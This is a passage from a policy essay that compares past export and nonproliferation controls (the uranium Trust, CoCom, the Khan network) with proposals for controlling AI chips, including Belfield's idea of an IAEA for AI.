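Groves forecast a long American monopoly. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* traces his estimates through the autumn of 1945. In September he expected the Soviet Union to need about eight years with a major effort, or up to ten at a normal pace. In October he told Congress that another powerful country would need 5 to 20 years, and in November he said 15 to 20 if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, who did not know about the Trust's hold on uranium, guessed five years from 1946. In October 1946, American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would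 have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. According to the CIA's account, this estimate hardly changed until the Soviet test of 29 August 1949.

People with more secret information generally gave longer estimates. Groves knew how little uranium the Soviets had, and Gordin agrees that the shortage was one of the main things that slowed them down. But Groves underestimated how far Stalin could push the Soviet economy and seems to have ignored espionage. Ord (2022) calls Soviet spying on the American and British programmes a dramatic success. The first Soviet bomb closely followed the American design used at Nagasaki. Moscow also knew about the Trust, because Donald Maclean, a senior official at the British embassy in Washington, was a Soviet agent.

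A bomb built from a stolen design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium. Soviet teams found roughly 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945, and the head of their programme reportedly thought it saved a year. Most of their early ore came from mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and by 1948 they had enough for industrial production. If 100 tons saved a year, the shortage that the Trust helped to cause probably delayed the Soviets by a year or more. The delay was cheap at $37.5 million, but much shorter than Groves had promised Congress.

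### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

After the Soviet test, the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful technology from communist countries. It started work in 1950 under an informal, secret "gentlemen's agreement". Members kept common lists of military goods, nuclear goods and civilian goods with military uses, and every member had to consent to the sale of a listed item. The United States has no agreed veto over sales of Dutch or Japanese chipmaking tools today.

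The CoCom allies argued for forty years about which goods to control. Mastanduno (1990), in *CoCom and American Export Control Policy*, describes trade with the East as one of the most divisive issues in the Atlantic alliance, with Washington generally wanting broader controls than its partners. Britain pressed for deep cuts to the control lists in the 1950s and got many of them. By 1984 the United States controlled a third more items than CoCom, according to *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc*, and some European companies avoided American technology because of licensing delays. But in the 1970s, when relations with Moscow improved, Washington asked for more exceptions to the controls than any ally.

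The worst quarrel was over a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. In June 1982 President Reagan extended an American ban on pipeline equipment to foreign subsidiaries and to European companies using American designs. European governments told their companies to deliver anyway, and he lifted the ban in November. Kellman (1985), in *The Crumbling Embargo?*, calls the episode an embarrassing display of impotence. The United States now makes a similar legal claim over foreign-made chips. Reagan's claim failed because the European governments wanted the gas and were willing to defy Washington openly.

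Companies could also cheat without their governments' support. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese firm, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape quiet submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, supplied the computer controls. The export papers described simpler machines that needed no special approval. CoCom learnt of the sale from a whistleblower at a trading company in late 1985, about two years after the machines reached a Leningrad shipyard. The first contract was worth about $17 million, while estimates in Washington put the cost of regaining the lost advantage in the billions.

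The damage is hard to measure because Soviet submarines were already getting quieter before the machines arrived. Norwegian police found that firms in other allied countries had made similar sales. The US Congress punished both companies with trade restrictions, and Japan and Norway tightened their enforcement. Those penalties may have deterred others, but they could not recover the propellers already made.

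Soviet computing still fell well behind. In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of large computers announced in 1964, and the first copies went into production in about 1972. The Agat, a Soviet computer modelled on the 1977 Apple II, reached mass production in about 1984. The Soviets were therefore seven or eight years behind in what they could make and further behind in quantity. By the late 1980s Americans had tens of millions of personal computers, while most estimates for the Soviet Union were in the hundreds of thousands.

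It is uncertain how much of the Soviet lag CoCom caused. Soviet factories were rewarded for meeting quotas, so they had little reason to improve their chips, and the decision to copy IBM drew engineers away from Soviet designs. The country also lagged in cars and household goods, which no one embargoed. CoCom probably mattered most for production equipment. Soviet engineers could take a smuggled chip apart and work out its circuits, but making millions of copies needed clean factories and precise machines, and each new generation of chips was harder to copy. China has much stronger manufacturers than the Soviet Union had, and they compete with one another, so the Soviet lag of seven years is a doubtful guide to how far controls could set China back.

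### Why so few states have nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine do. Since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, only India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have acquired them, and South Africa later dismantled its bombs.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to get them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and in return they may buy civilian nuclear technology. After India used a Canadian-supplied reactor to make plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on common lists of goods to control.

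The controls had serious gaps. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch company that helped to develop centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with centrifuge designs and a list of suppliers. Export lists covered whole enrichment plants better than their parts, so Pakistani agents bought parts one at a time from European firms. Pakistan could probably build a bomb by the mid-1980s, about ten years after Khan left the Netherlands.

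Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, but buying the designs and parts did not give these countries the engineers to make them work. Libya also received a warhead design but never had a working enrichment plant. It gave up its weapons programme in December 2003, two months after American and allied officials seized a shipload of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Iran built a large enrichment industry but is not known to have made a weapon. North Korea did make one, although its first bomb, tested in 2006, used plutonium from its own reactor.

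Germany and Japan could both build nuclear bombs. They have none because they rely on American protection and have treaty promises to keep, not because controls stopped them. In South Korea and Taiwan, controls and alliances worked together. The United States got France to cancel the sale of a plutonium-separation plant to South Korea in the 1970s, and it made Taiwan close a research reactor in 1988. Both governments depended on American protection, which Washington could threaten to withdraw.

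Supply controls seem to have mattered most in countries with weak industry, and security guarantees and treaties in countries with strong industry. In both groups, the attempts that failed usually did so because the government gave up. Controls slowed them enough for inspectors to discover the work or for an ally to apply pressure. Where a capable government kept going, as in the Soviet Union, India and Pakistan, controls only delayed it. China has strong industry and no American security guarantee that could be withdrawn.

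### Are AI chips like uranium?

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) uses the nuclear system as a model for AI. Belfield proposes an international agency to set safety standards and inspect large AI projects, backed by a Secure Chips Agreement. Only countries that met the standards could import advanced chips.

He compares training a model to enriching uranium, so a data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant and a chip to a centrifuge. Chips are more like centrifuges than like uranium ore. The Trust lost its hold on ore because governments found it in many places once they looked. Chips and centrifuges have to be manufactured, and Pakistan took about ten years to build centrifuges even with stolen designs.

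In one respect, chips should be easier to control than centrifuges. Belfield notes that each sensitive item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Uranium from 1950 is as useful as uranium mined today, but Belfield also points out that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because newer ones soon outclass them.

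But nuclear material is easier to detect than AI chips, which emit no radiation. Detectors can find it at a port, and inspectors can wipe a surface and learn from a few particles whether someone enriched uranium there. Highly enriched uranium also has few civilian uses, so finding it is suspicious in itself, whereas thousands of legitimate businesses buy AI chips.

Belfield tries to answer three other objections to an IAEA for AI. The first is that governments do not agree on the danger, and he replies that they increasingly do and that testing models will supply more evidence. The second is that AI is intangible software, and he replies that training it takes huge amounts of equipment and electricity. The third is that the IAEA has failed, which he rejects because most assessments credit it with real success. His reply about equipment and electricity applies to training but not to the finished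 model. Someone who steals a weights file only has to pay to run the model, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still has the hardest work to do.

Belfield also admits that his agreement would encourage smuggling and substitute production, but in 2024 he thought there was little smuggling. Epoch AI's later median estimate was that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. Unlike the present American controls, his proposal would let a country earn access by accepting inspections. A similar offer persuaded most countries to join the nuclear treaty. China might refuse Belfield's offer, particularly if American inspectors or officials decided who had passed.

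The analogy is weakest on how much material a rival needs. The IAEA counts highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for a bomb. Physics keeps that amount nearly constant, but the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. If training a dangerous model took 100,000 chips today and methods improved three- to sixfold a year, three years from now it would take about 460 to 3,700 of the same chips. Belfield says that large improvements in algorithms would weaken his case.
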